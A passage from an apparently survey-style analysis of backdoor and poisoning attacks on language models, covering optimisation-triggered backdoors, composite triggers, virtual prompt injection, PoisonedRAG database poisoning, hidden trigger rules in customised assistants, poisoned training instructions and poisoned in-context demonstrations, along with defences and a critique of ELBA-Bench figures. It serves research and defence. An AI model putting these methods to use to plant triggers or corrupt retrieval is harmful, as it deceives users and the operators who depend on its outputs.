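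This benefit is smaller than it seems for an attacker who has the model's weights, because they can fine-tune a private copy with "cf" and search for a better trigger only if that fails. Consistency matters more to someone who poisons a public dataset without knowing which model will learn from it. But GBTL needs gradients from some model, and Qiang and colleagues tested each trigger only on models from one family.

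### Backdoors that inference optimisation activates

A similar name has come to refer to a quite different attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, describe "optimization-triggered" backdoors, and their optimisation is the work that serving software does to make a finished model run faster. Such software merges operations, reorders calculations or stores numbers at lower precision, which slightly changes the rounding inside the model. Wang and colleagues turn these differences into a condition for the backdoor:

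$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} y^{\dagger} & \text{if the token trigger is present and the optimised backend is running}\\ y^{*}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y^{\dagger}$ is the target output and $y^{*}(x)$ the normal answer to the input $x$. A company might download the model, test it in the standard mode and find nothing, even on inputs that contain the trigger. The backdoor would become active when the company switched to a faster backend for its customers, although nobody had tampered with the serving software.

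To build the backdoor, Wang and colleagues find a layer where the standard and optimised modes differ consistently and edit a few of its weights to widen the gap. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the edit covers 2.44% of one layer's gate projection, a matrix that controls which signals pass through. They then fine-tune the later layers with a loss that has four equally weighted terms, one for each combination of clean or triggered input and standard or optimised mode. They train the model to give the target output only for triggered input in the optimised mode. On seven open models, the average attack success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the backend.

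The attacker in this scheme chooses a fixed token trigger in advance, and the scheme does not use the gradient calculations in GBTL. Its success rates are therefore not evidence about whether searching for a better token helps.

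## Backdoor objectives built for one task

GBTL's search uses the same loss for film reviews and voice commands, changing only the target output. An attacker can also design the objective around how the victim system works. Composite backdoors (CBA) exploit the separate parts of the prompts that many chat models read, virtual prompt injection (VPI) exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, and PoisonedRAG exploits the document search that many question-answering systems run before they answer.

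### A trigger spread over several parts of the prompt

A common prompt template has an instruction, such as a request to detect whether a tweet is hateful, and an input, which is the tweet. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word, or "key", in each part. The backdoor should activate only when both keys are in their assigned parts. Ordinary words such as "instantly" and "frankly" can serve as keys, because a user is unlikely to put the right word in each part by accident.

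A model trained only on clean examples and fully triggered ones tends to learn a cruder rule, in which either key is enough. Huang and colleagues therefore add "negative" samples, which contain some of the keys and keep the correct answer. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, so can choose the whole objective:

$$\mathbf{w}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{p}),s)+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{+}}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{p}_{+}),s_{+})+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{-}}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{p}_{-}),s)\Big\}$$

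Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathbf{w}$ its weights, $\mathbf{p}$ a clean prompt and $s$ the normal answer. The prompt $\mathbf{p}_{+}$ contains every key, and $s_{+}$ is the target output. The prompt $\mathbf{p}_{-}$ contains only some of the keys or has keys in the wrong places. Without the last term, this is the joint loss of an ordinary backdoor. The last term is large when a partial trigger changes the model's answer.

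A prompt with $n$ parts and one key for each has $2^n-2$ ways to include some keys but not all, which is 2 for two parts and 30 for five. After training on both of these combinations for a two-part prompt, the model still gave the target output when both keys appeared in the same part, although no training example had combined them that way. It had learned the keys without learning which part each belonged in, so Huang and colleagues added three more sets of negative samples, with both keys in the instruction, both in the input, and the two keys swapped.

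They then measured seven false trigger rates. Five were for these arrangements, and two were for a single key in the wrong part, which the model had not seen in training. The table gives their results on Emotion, a dataset of short messages with six possible labels, for two sizes of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2.

| Model | Fully triggered samples, as share of training set | ASR | Highest of the seven false trigger rates | Clean accuracy |
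|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 16.50% | 2.97% | 91.97% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1% | 28.10% | 16.73% | 93.23% |
| LLaMA 7B | 3% | 100.00% | 2.06% | 93.03% |
| LLaMA 30B | none | 16.07% | 1.78% | 92.47% |
| LLaMA 30B | 1% | 50.77% | 39.38% | 93.63% |
| LLaMA 30B | 3% | 96.53% | 2.93% | 94.00% |
| LLaMA 30B | 5% | 50.27% | 0.87% | 94.07% |
| LLaMA 30B | 10% | 100.00% | 1.19% | 93.70% |

The ASR includes messages that already belong to the target class, "joy", so it is about 16% even for an unattacked model. The false trigger rate excludes them. Excluding those messages from both measures, the smaller model with 1% poisoning gave the target label to roughly 15% of messages when both keys were present and 16.73% when only the input key was present, so it had not learned the composite rule at all. With 3% poisoning, the highest false trigger rate was no higher than the unattacked model's ordinary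 error.

The "3%" understates how much data the attack needs, because it counts only fully triggered samples and each of the five negative sets is the same size. For Emotion's 16,000 training messages, this means 480 triggered samples and 2,400 negative ones, together equal to 18% of the training set. At the default setting of 10%, the altered samples amount to 60%. A provider who trains the model can easily supply them, but someone slipping examples into a public dataset would have trouble hiding so many.

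Negative samples can also weaken the backdoor. On LLaMA 30B, the ASR fell from 96.53% to 50.27% when the share rose from 3% to 5%, and six of the seven false trigger rates also fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to associate the keys with normal behaviour. On GPT-J, halving the number of negative samples raised the false trigger rate for the instruction key alone from 3.44% to 35.11%. The attacker has to balance positive and negative samples, and that balance was unstable at low poisoning rates.

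In every poisoned run on the three LLaMA sizes, clean accuracy on Emotion was at least as high as the unattacked model's, possibly because the negative samples are correctly labelled and act as extra training data. For free-form instructions, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which would miss a decline in the quality of written answers. They also tried the attack on models that take images as input, using a red patch in the image as one key and a word as the other. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but the word alone did so more than 60% of the time in some low-poisoning runs. ELBA-Bench did not reproduce the low false trigger rates on text either.

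### A topic as the trigger

A CBA attacker or an accomplice still has to type the keys, which a topic trigger makes unnecessary. In virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues presented in 2024, the attacker chooses a topic and writes a "virtual prompt", an instruction that the user never sees. *LoRAScan* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors in LoRA weights, describes a model that responds as if someone had appended this instruction to the user's message. In symbols, the attacker wants

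$$\text{response}(x)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{M}(x\oplus v) & \text{if } x \text{ is about the chosen topic}\\ \mathcal{M}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the normal model, $x$ the user's message and $v$ the virtual prompt. To make a poisoned sample, the attacker takes a question on the topic, appends $v$, collects the answer and stores it with the original question. The virtual prompt is absent from the training data, and only its effect on the answers remains.

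A classifier backdoor has one target label, $y_t$, so the backdoor loss can compare every triggered answer with it. In VPI, the target for each question is the answer a model would give if it followed the hidden instruction $v$. If $v$ asked for unfavourable descriptions of a company, an answer about its history and one about its prices would have little text in common. This makes the backdoor harder to notice, since there is no fixed string to look for. It also makes success harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether an answer is slanted and compare it with what the model wrote before the attack.

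ELBA-Bench includes a method labelled VPI, but its trigger is a fixed phrase rather than a topic. Liu and colleagues inserted "discussing Joe Biden" at any position in the instruction and trained the model to respond with a fixed label. A film review classified under such an instruction is still about a film, so the test cannot measure how well a model recognises a subject or how often questions on neighbouring subjects activate the backdoor.

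Liu and colleagues found the topic phrase "essentially ineffective" for writing harmful text and faulty code, and replaced it. In the code task, the new trigger was an explicit instruction to insert the target line into the program, and ASR ranged from 63.33% to 96.37% across seven models. An unpoisoned model that follows instructions might well insert the line too, so without results for one, readers cannot separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary instruction-following.

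Liu and colleagues' results do contain useful evidence of how VPI affects clean behaviour. On three of four classification datasets, the VPI version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was within one point of the most accurate poisoned model. VPI did much worse on the code task, where they measured the share of ordinary programming requests that produce working code free of the target line. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, this share was 64.33% after VPI and between 86.33% and 87.67% after the five other attacks. VPI had the lowest share on six of the seven models, so this version did the most damage on free-form writing, the kind of task that virtual prompts are meant for. It is unclear whether the code got worse or the model had started to insert the line without the trigger.

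### Planted texts that a system must find and believe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A retriever turns the question and the stored texts into embeddings, scores each text by how similar its embedding is to the question's, and passes the $k$ best matches to the language model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) attacks the database. The attacker picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook, and adds a few texts to the database, for example by editing Wikipedia.

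The attacker cannot read the database or query the system's language model. In the black-box version of the attack, the retriever is out of reach too, while in the white-box version the attacker has its parameters. The objective covers the whole system:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\text{LLM}\big(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

$Q_i$ is one of $M$ target questions and $R_i$ its false answer. $\mathcal{D}$ is the original database, $\Gamma$ the set of planted texts, and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of $k$ texts that the retriever returns. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the ASR.

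The attacker can hardly optimise this directly, without access to the language model. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that each planted text $P$ should meet:

- **Retrieval condition:** $P\in\mathcal{E}(Q;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$, so the retriever ranks $P$ among its $k$ best matches for the question.
- **Generation condition:** $\text{LLM}(Q;\,P)=R$, so the model gives the false answer when $P$ is its only context.

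These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no answer, and a persuasive false passage may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues split each text into two pieces, $P=S\oplus I$. The piece $I$ is a short false passage written by a language model. They test it by using it as the only context, and regenerate it if the false answer does not follow. This took one to three attempts on average. The piece $S$ makes the whole text resemble the question. In the black-box attack, $S$ is the question itself. In the white-box attack, HotFlip, a gradient-guided word-swapping method from 2017, adjusts $S$ to raise the similarity score.

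### Why success is roughly a product

If the attacker plants one text and the false answer never appears without it, the overall success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr(\text{retrieved})\times\Pr(\text{false answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

An attack with a 50% chance of retrieval and, once retrieved, a 90% chance of producing the intended output succeeds 45% of the time. The success rate is low if either probability is low, and raising a probability that is already close to 100% barely increases it.

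Zou and colleagues plant five texts for each question and the retriever returns five, so the exact expression is a sum over the number $m$ of planted texts that reach the model:

$$\text{ASR}=\sum_{m=0}^{5}\Pr(m\text{ retrieved})\,g(m)$$

where $g(m)$ is the rate of false answers when $m$ of the five texts are planted. They measured $g$ by controlling the mix. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, it was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

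Only average retrieval rates are available, so there are two simple ways to estimate the sum. If all five texts are retrieved for some questions and none for the rest, the sum is the average retrieval rate times $g(5)$. With 96% retrieval on NQ, this gives 0.96 × 1.00, or 96%. If the same number of texts is retrieved for every question, that number is 4.8, and interpolating between $g(4) = 90\%$ and $g(5) = 100\%$ gives 98%. The measured ASR was 97%.

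The table repeats the calculation for MS-MARCO, a set of questions people asked the Bing search engine, and for an attack that plants only the false passage, on the assumption that the passage alone is as convincing as the full text.

| Planted text | Dataset | Average retrieval rate | Product estimate | Even-spread estimate | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and false passage | NQ | 96% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
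| False passage only | NQ | 48% | 48% | 79% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | MS-MARCO | 89% | 88% | 96% | 91% |
| False passage only | MS-MARCO | 36% | 36% | 61% | 57% |

All four measured rates lie between the estimates. The product is accurate when retrieval is nearly complete but too low when retrieval is partial, because two or three planted texts among five are often enough for the attack to succeed.

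The table also shows that adding the question to the false passage to improve retrieval raised the ASR by 28 points on NQ and 34 on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the false passage alone had a 99% retrieval rate and an ASR of 100%, so adding the question could not raise it further. Planting the question without the passage gave an ASR of only 2% to 6% across the three datasets, despite perfect retrieval.

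The product explains why the gradient search added so little. On NQ, HotFlip raised retrieval from 96% to 100% but garbled the start of each text, which lowered $g(5)$ from 100% to 97%. The product rose only from 96% to 97%, and the measured ASR was 97% for both versions. On HotpotQA, retrieval was already perfect, so the garbling simply lowered the ASR from 99% to 94%. The optimised version took about 26 seconds per text, while copying the question took almost no time.

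### The original experiment

Zou and colleagues used databases of 2.7 million texts for NQ, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, in ten rounds of ten. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer for each question and checked by hand that it was wrong. Without an attack, Google's PaLM 2, their default model, correctly answered 70% of the questions from NQ, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

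Under the black-box attack, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight language models, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. These figures need little correction for a base rate, unlike those for two-class datasets. When the planted texts were instead made by greedy coordinate gradient search, they never reached the model in this experiment, and the attacker's answer appeared only 1% or 2% of the time.

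The scoring counts a response as a success if it contains the false answer anywhere. The attack therefore gets credit when GPT-4 replies that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one. Manual checking of the NQ answers lowered the black-box rate from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and from 92% to 87% for GPT-3.5, and raised it by a point for PaLM 2.

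To test clean behaviour, Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 NQ questions that the attacker had not targeted. In the black-box attack, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box attack, it returned one for 0.9%, and 0.4% of the answers changed. This is strong evidence that the attack has little effect on other questions, though it comes from one dataset and only ten target questions in each round. The retriever returned a planted text about the Death Stars in *Star Wars* for a question about a *Star Wars* television series, so an attacker with thousands of targets in one subject would probably affect more related questions.

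### ELBA-Bench's question-answering comparison

Liu and colleagues ran the black-box form of PoisonedRAG on the same three datasets with nine language models. They report an ASR of at least 90% in all 27 pairs of model and dataset. ICLAttack, which puts poisoned demonstrations in the prompt, had an ASR of 12% to 38% on the four commercial models and 51% to 72% on the open ones. They conclude from these results that backdoor optimisation fitted to the task has "universal efficacy and superior robustness".

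Some of the 27 pairs duplicate others. The rows for the 13-billion- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna are identical for all four attacks on all three datasets, twelve matching figures in all. The duplication appears in both the preprint and the published ACL version. Zou and colleagues had tested both models and got different figures for each.

| Model | ELBA-Bench: NQ / HotpotQA / MS-MARCO | Zou and colleagues: NQ / HotpotQA / MS-MARCO |
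|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% / 98% / 90% | 92% / 98% / 89% |
| Vicuna 7B | 97% / 94% / 90% | 88% / 94% / 89% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% / 97% / 92% | 95% / 97% / 92% |
| Vicuna 33B | 95% / 97% / 92% | 91% / 96% / 89% |

The 33B row is probably a copying error, which leaves at most 24 distinct results for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues had already tested every model in the comparison except Claude 3. Of the 24 figures that both papers report, 18 are the same to the percentage point. If the true rate were about 95%, two independent samples of 100 questions would give the same figure less than a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues probably reused the original questions and planted texts, or carried over the published figures, so their comparison adds little independent confirmation. The other six figures are all higher in ELBA-Bench, and include the only four that were below 90% in the original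 paper.

PoisonedRAG and ICLAttack also serve different purposes. PoisonedRAG adds no trigger to the user's question. The attacker chooses the question in advance, plants five texts for it and waits for somebody to ask it, so the question itself is the only thing resembling a trigger. Zou and colleagues call their method a knowledge corruption attack and contrast it with backdoors, which tamper with a model's training. The attacker has to write new texts for each new question, whereas a conventional trigger should work on any input.

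ICLAttack was designed for demonstrations in a classification prompt, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to retrieval with little change. They kept its trigger, "I watched this 3D movie", which suits film reviews. For each question, they told GPT-4 to write six sentences on its topic without repeating its meaning. Each sentence ended in the trigger and was paired with the attacker's answer. The model therefore saw the false answer beside sentences that differed from the question, while PoisonedRAG's texts stated it as a fact in reply to the exact question. The gap between the two attacks reflects this difference in fit at least as much as any general advantage of optimisation. The instruction attack in the same comparison was no better suited to retrieval, yet it beat PoisonedRAG by a point on one pair with Claude 3.

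Zou and colleagues' own results also contradict "universal". PoisonedRAG's black-box ASR on NQ fell from 97% to 77% against Self-RAG, a system that trains the model to judge the passages it retrieves. Against an agent that searches in several steps, it was 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the ASR from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, but filtering by perplexity could not remove the planted texts without discarding many clean ones. When the retriever returned 50 texts instead of 5, planted texts could make up at most a tenth of the context, and the ASR on HotpotQA was still 41%, compared with 99% in the default setting, where they can fill every place.

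PoisonedRAG shows the same weakness when attackers plant fewer texts. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, its success rate was between 44% and 54%, depending on the dataset. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, and reports better results than earlier attacks.

For its question-answering tests, ELBA-Bench reports only the attack success rate, not accuracy on clean questions, for PoisonedRAG, ICLAttack and every other method it compares. Its results therefore cannot support the claim that fitting a backdoor to the task preserves normal performance. For PoisonedRAG, the evidence for that claim comes from Zou and colleagues' 1,000 untargeted questions.

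## Instructions that carry the trigger rule

PoisonedRAG's planted texts state a false answer in plain language, so the attack does not need the model's weights. An attacker can also state the trigger rule in plain language, in a prompt that the model reads before every input. Alternatively, the instruction itself can be the trigger. The attacker adds a harmless-looking instruction to the training data, and the model learns to give the target output whenever it reads that instruction.

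### A rule hidden in a customised assistant

Services such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people build an assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, then share it. Users cannot see these instructions, which protects the builder's work but also gives a dishonest builder somewhere to hide a rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, study an attacker who writes the hidden instructions and controls nothing else. A company such as OpenAI runs the model, and the victim connects the assistant to an application. On each use, the model reads

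$$\text{prompt}=T(I_t,\ I_b,\ D,\ x)$$

where $T$ is a template, $I_t$ the honest task description, $I_b$ the attacker's rule, $D$ a set of four clean demonstrations and $x$ the user's input. The model has never seen the rule before. It follows the rule for the same reason that it follows the task description, which is that its developers trained it to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested rules tied to three kinds of trigger:

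- **A word.** The rule assigns a fixed label to any text that contains "cf".
- **A sentence structure.** The rule assigns the label to sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when" or "if". The attacker has software rephrase the input into that form.
- **A meaning.** The assistant sorts texts by topic and then by sentiment, and the rule fixes the sentiment for one topic, so that all world news counts as negative, for example. Like other topic triggers, this one needs no change to the input.

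The experiments covered five datasets and six models: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral, the larger Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. On SMS, a spam-detection dataset of text messages, the word trigger had an ASR of 100% on every model. Across all the datasets, its ASR was never below 96.6% on GPT-4, but it fell to 56.0% on Llama 2 and to 29.3% on Mixtral, the latter on a six-class dataset where random guessing would give 16.7%. The structure trigger was weaker on the fourteen-class DBpedia, with an ASR of 38.1% to 59.0% on Llama 2 and 85.1% to 91.9% on GPT-4.

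Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their test on arithmetic word problems, in which the rule was to answer any problem containing "cf" with a fixed number, mostly supports this. The attack success rate was 86.5% to 94.0% on the three commercial models, 51.0% on Llama 2, 12.0% on Mistral and 8.5% on Mixtral, so size alone does not explain the differences.

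A real assistant may have long instructions, which can weaken the rule's effect. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 61 words to 1,084, the ASR on film reviews stayed at 100% on GPT-4 but fell from 96.7% to 48.3% on Llama 2. With two balanced classes, a model that ignored the rule would have an ASR of about 48.3%.

### What the rule costs on clean inputs

Zhang and colleagues also ran each model with benign instructions, which provides a baseline for clean accuracy. They describe the effect of the word and structure rules as negligible. That is fair for GPT-4, whose accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 points under the word rule. But the description doesn't fit Claude 3 on SMS, where accuracy fell from 94.3% to 83.5% under a word rule with "spam" as the target, and to 75.5% under the matching structure rule.

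Accuracy sometimes rose when the instructions included a trigger rule. Llama 2 scored 78.5% on film reviews with benign instructions and 91.8% with a rule about subordinate clauses, although that rule gives no guidance on judging reviews. Prompt wording can evidently move accuracy by many points for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so small changes in either direction are weak evidence of the backdoor's effect on accuracy.

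Liu and colleagues included this attack in ELBA-Bench. On Llama 2 7B, the ASR was 100% on two datasets and 97.60% on a third, but only 50.43% on DBpedia. Corrected for class balance, the DBpedia figure implies that the rule converted roughly 47% of the inputs from other classes. Clean accuracy was between 72.93% and 83.50%.

ELBA-Bench reports no unattacked baseline, so those accuracies do not show that the attack left normal performance intact. Its fine-tuned models mostly score above 92%, but they cannot serve as a baseline because fine-tuning teaches the task as well as the backdoor. The closest available baseline is from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same model and datasets. The table lists it beside their word-trigger results, whose ranges cover the different target labels they tried.

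| Dataset | Benign CACC, Zhang and colleagues | Attacked CACC, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, Zhang and colleagues | Attacked CACC, ELBA-Bench | ASR, ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.5% | 82.5–85.5% | 94.2–96.7% | 83.50% | 100% |
| SMS | 80.0% | 78.2–78.5% | 100% | 79.50% | 100% |
| DBpedia | 72.0% | 71.1–74.5% | 57.4–89.1% | 72.93% | 50.43% |
| AGNews | 82.7% | 73.0–82.9% | 96.7–99.8% | 79.00% | 97.60% |

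Compared with this borrowed baseline, the ELBA-Bench attack lowered Llama 2's accuracy by at most 3.7 points, on the news dataset AGNews, and accuracy on the film reviews rose by 5 points. The comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues may have used different prompts and test examples. The loss of accuracy also depends on the target label. In the original experiments on AGNews, the attack lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 9.7 points when the target was "World" and did not lower it when the target was "Technology".

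ELBA-Bench also applied the attack to question answering with retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, the ASR ranged from 97% on Claude 3 to 46% on Llama 2 13B, with 53% on Llama 2 7B. The base rate for open questions is close to zero, so the attack on Llama 2 7B worked about half the time, and Liu and colleagues are too harsh in calling it a complete failure. On this dataset, all four commercial models were more vulnerable (76% to 97%) than the open ones (46% to 53%). This did not hold on MS-MARCO, where the ASR was 80% on Llama 2 7B and 69% on GPT-4.

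### A harmless instruction as the trigger

Instruction tuning needs large collections of tasks paired with written instructions, which organisations often pay crowd workers to write. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, consider a worker who contributes a few malicious instructions. The attacker replaces the instruction on about 1% of the training examples, such as 69 of 6,920 film reviews, without changing the reviews or their correct labels. All 69 reviews are positive, so the attacker's instruction appears in training only with the answer "positive".

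After training, the trigger rule does not appear in the prompt. For example, when an instruction asks for an honest opinion of some reviews and a negative review follows, the model answers "positive". The attacker needs no access to the model, but the prompt must contain the poisoned instruction at the time of use. Any user can include it in a chat window, but only the developer can include it in an application with a fixed instruction.

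Xu and colleagues suspect that the attack works because instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the text that follows. It may also work because the new instruction hides the task, which would offset the usual weakness of clean-label samples. If the instruction no longer makes the question clear, the review is less useful for predicting the label, and linking the instruction directly to the label reduces the training loss more.

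Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions by giving ChatGPT a few examples with reversed labels and asking what instruction could have produced them. They compared these instructions with other triggers on Flan-T5, over three runs with different poisoned samples. They measured attack success rate only on inputs outside the target class.

| Trigger | SST-2 (film reviews) | HateSpeech | Tweet Emotion | TREC (question types) | Average ASR |
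|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the input (BadNets) | 5.08% | 35.94% | 9.00% | 18.26% | 17.07% |
| Learned words in the input (BITE) | 53.84% | 70.96% | 45.50% | 13.57% | 45.97% |
| "cf" inserted into the instruction | 6.07% | 35.42% | 45.69% | 0.48% | 21.92% |
| Irrelevant text replacing the instruction | 96.20% | 97.92% | 27.58% | 100.00% | 80.43% |
| ChatGPT's instruction | 99.31% | 94.53% | 88.49% | 99.12% | 95.36% |

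With ChatGPT's instruction, the poisoned model's clean accuracy was within 0.7 points of the unpoisoned model's on all four datasets. This is good evidence that the attack preserves normal behaviour, because the comparison uses the same model and training procedure. Moving a rare word from the input to the instruction helped little on average, so most of the gain came from replacing the whole instruction.

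Xu and colleagues did not give the poisoned instructions to an unpoisoned model, so the base rate is uncertain. On HateSpeech, three triggers that were weak elsewhere all scored about 35%, which suggests that the unpoisoned model already made this error on about a third of the relevant inputs. The backdoor would then have added about 60 percentage points there.

In ELBA-Bench, this attack had a 100% ASR on all four datasets for both sizes of Llama 2. Its clean accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model was within a point of the most accurate fine-tuning attack on each dataset. On Emotion, however, it had the lowest clean accuracy of the seven fine-tuning attacks on all three models tested, 4 to 8 points behind the next lowest. Liu and colleagues do not report its false trigger rate.

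That omission matters because a learned instruction may be an imprecise trigger. Xu and colleagues used compressed or encoded instructions as triggers and found that the ASR could remain high at test time with only the first 10% of the text. Raghuram and colleagues found that shortening a brief, natural phrase had a much larger effect. Keeping only "seriously" from "tell me seriously" cut the ASR on film reviews from 99.23% to 20.94%. Encoded text is unlike anything in the clean data, so the model may be able to recognise it from a fragment.

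### Inspecting the instructions

An attack prompt has to state its rule somewhere, so the obvious defence is to inspect the prompt. Zhang and colleagues inserted a rule into 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and asked language models to find it. When asked to judge each prompt as a whole, GPT-4 caught 84.8% of the poisoned prompts and wrongly flagged 25.3% of the clean ones. When asked to look for any single sentence that made the output depend on a condition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught every poisoned prompt, with false alarm rates of 5.8% and 7.7% respectively.

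These rates are still a problem at scale. OpenAI has counted more than 3 million customised assistants, so a 5.8% false alarm rate would mean about 174,000 of them are wrongly flagged. If one assistant in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of those flagged would have one. The test also covered only one rule, which was openly worded.

Newer models are better at detecting instructions that carry a trigger rule, but they remain vulnerable to them. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to audit the instructions from Zhang and colleagues' attacks. It flagged them all with no false alarms, but the sample was tiny, apparently one instruction per attack checked five times.

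Chen and colleagues then adapted the word rule to make four recent models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3) report vulnerable code as safe. The average ASR was 97.2% on a test of only 47 code samples. With honest instructions, the trigger produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the rule. Chen and colleagues also developed an automated way to disguise such rules, and the auditor missed the disguised versions in 60% to 100% of checks.

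Defences on the user's side have to work without seeing the instructions. ONION, which filters out odd words, detected the word trigger in 96% to 97% of inputs on three datasets but in only 25% of text messages. It detected the structure trigger in at most 22% of inputs on any dataset, and a topic trigger adds no words for it to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to each input that told the model to ignore the special instruction. For the word trigger on GPT-3.5, this lowered the ASR only from 99.8% to 98.5%. For the topic trigger, it is unclear whether the sentence had any effect. They report that the average ASR on the five models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%, but their main results for the same dataset, topic and target give those models an average of 62.6% with no defence. The added sentence also referred to the rule by its heading in the hidden prompt,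 which a real user would not know.

Poisoned instructions are harder to detect by inspection because they don't state the trigger rule. ONION lowered the ASR of ChatGPT's instructions by 0.35 to 3.52 points. SEAM, which retrains the model on randomly labelled data, removed much more of the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy. Further fine-tuning on a different dataset left the ASR between 73.89% and 100%. Xu and colleagues describe this as no significant decrease, though the ASR of the film-review backdoor fell from 99.31% to 78.90% after fine-tuning on hate speech data.

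The most useful defence in their tests was to put correct examples in the prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, two clean demonstrations per label cut the ASR on film reviews from 96.5% to 48.6%. The chat version, which Meta had also trained on human feedback, was harder to poison. Its ASR was 76.3%, and clean demonstrations lowered this to 42.2%.

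## Mixing clean and poisoned examples in the prompt

Xu and colleagues trained instruction backdoors into a model's weights and found that clean examples in the prompt weakened them. But a few poisoned examples in the prompt can make an unaltered model apply an attacker's rule to the next query. Attackers usually include clean examples too, and the ratio of clean to poisoned examples affects both the attack's success and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

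### A rule that lasts for one prompt

A model that classifies text by in-context learning reads an optional instruction, a series of worked examples and then the query. It outputs the label that is most probable as a continuation of that whole text. A rule planted by poisoned examples lasts only while they stay in the prompt, but an application can put the same examples before every query. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a spam filter of this kind, whose users can submit messages but cannot control the examples.

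A few examples can override an explicit instruction. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructed both models to protect 18 kinds of personal information that appeared earlier in a conversation. GPT-4 protected all of them until the prompt included examples of an assistant revealing such information. With three of these examples, both models leaked all 18 kinds. This test had no trigger. A backdoor is harder to teach because the examples must also show the model when to behave differently.

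Suppose the task is to label film reviews and the target output is "negative". The table shows which of three possible rules fit each type of example.

| Example in the prompt | "Always answer negative" | "Judge the review" | "Answer negative if the trigger appears, otherwise judge the review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered negative review, labelled negative | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| Triggered positive review, labelled negative | agrees | conflicts | agrees |
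| Clean positive review, labelled positive | conflicts | agrees | agrees |
| Clean negative review, labelled negative | agrees | agrees | agrees |

The table shows what the examples can establish, although a model does not check rules one by one. Poisoned demonstrations alone fit both the backdoor and a rule that always answers "negative", which would ruin accuracy on clean reviews. In *BadChain* (2024), which poisons worked reasoning problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell to near zero as the share of poisoned examples grew. Adding clean positive reviews rules out the constant answer and leaves the trigger as the visible difference between the clean and poisoned examples.

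Demonstrations also show the model what the task is. *BadTemplate* (2026) studies a backdoor in the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Increasing the number of demonstrations from zero to two raised both the model's accuracy and the attack success rate, and further demonstrations added little.

### Two meanings of "adversarial demonstration"

Liu and colleagues use "adversarial demonstration" as another name for a poisoned demonstration, so the attack needs the trigger in the query too.

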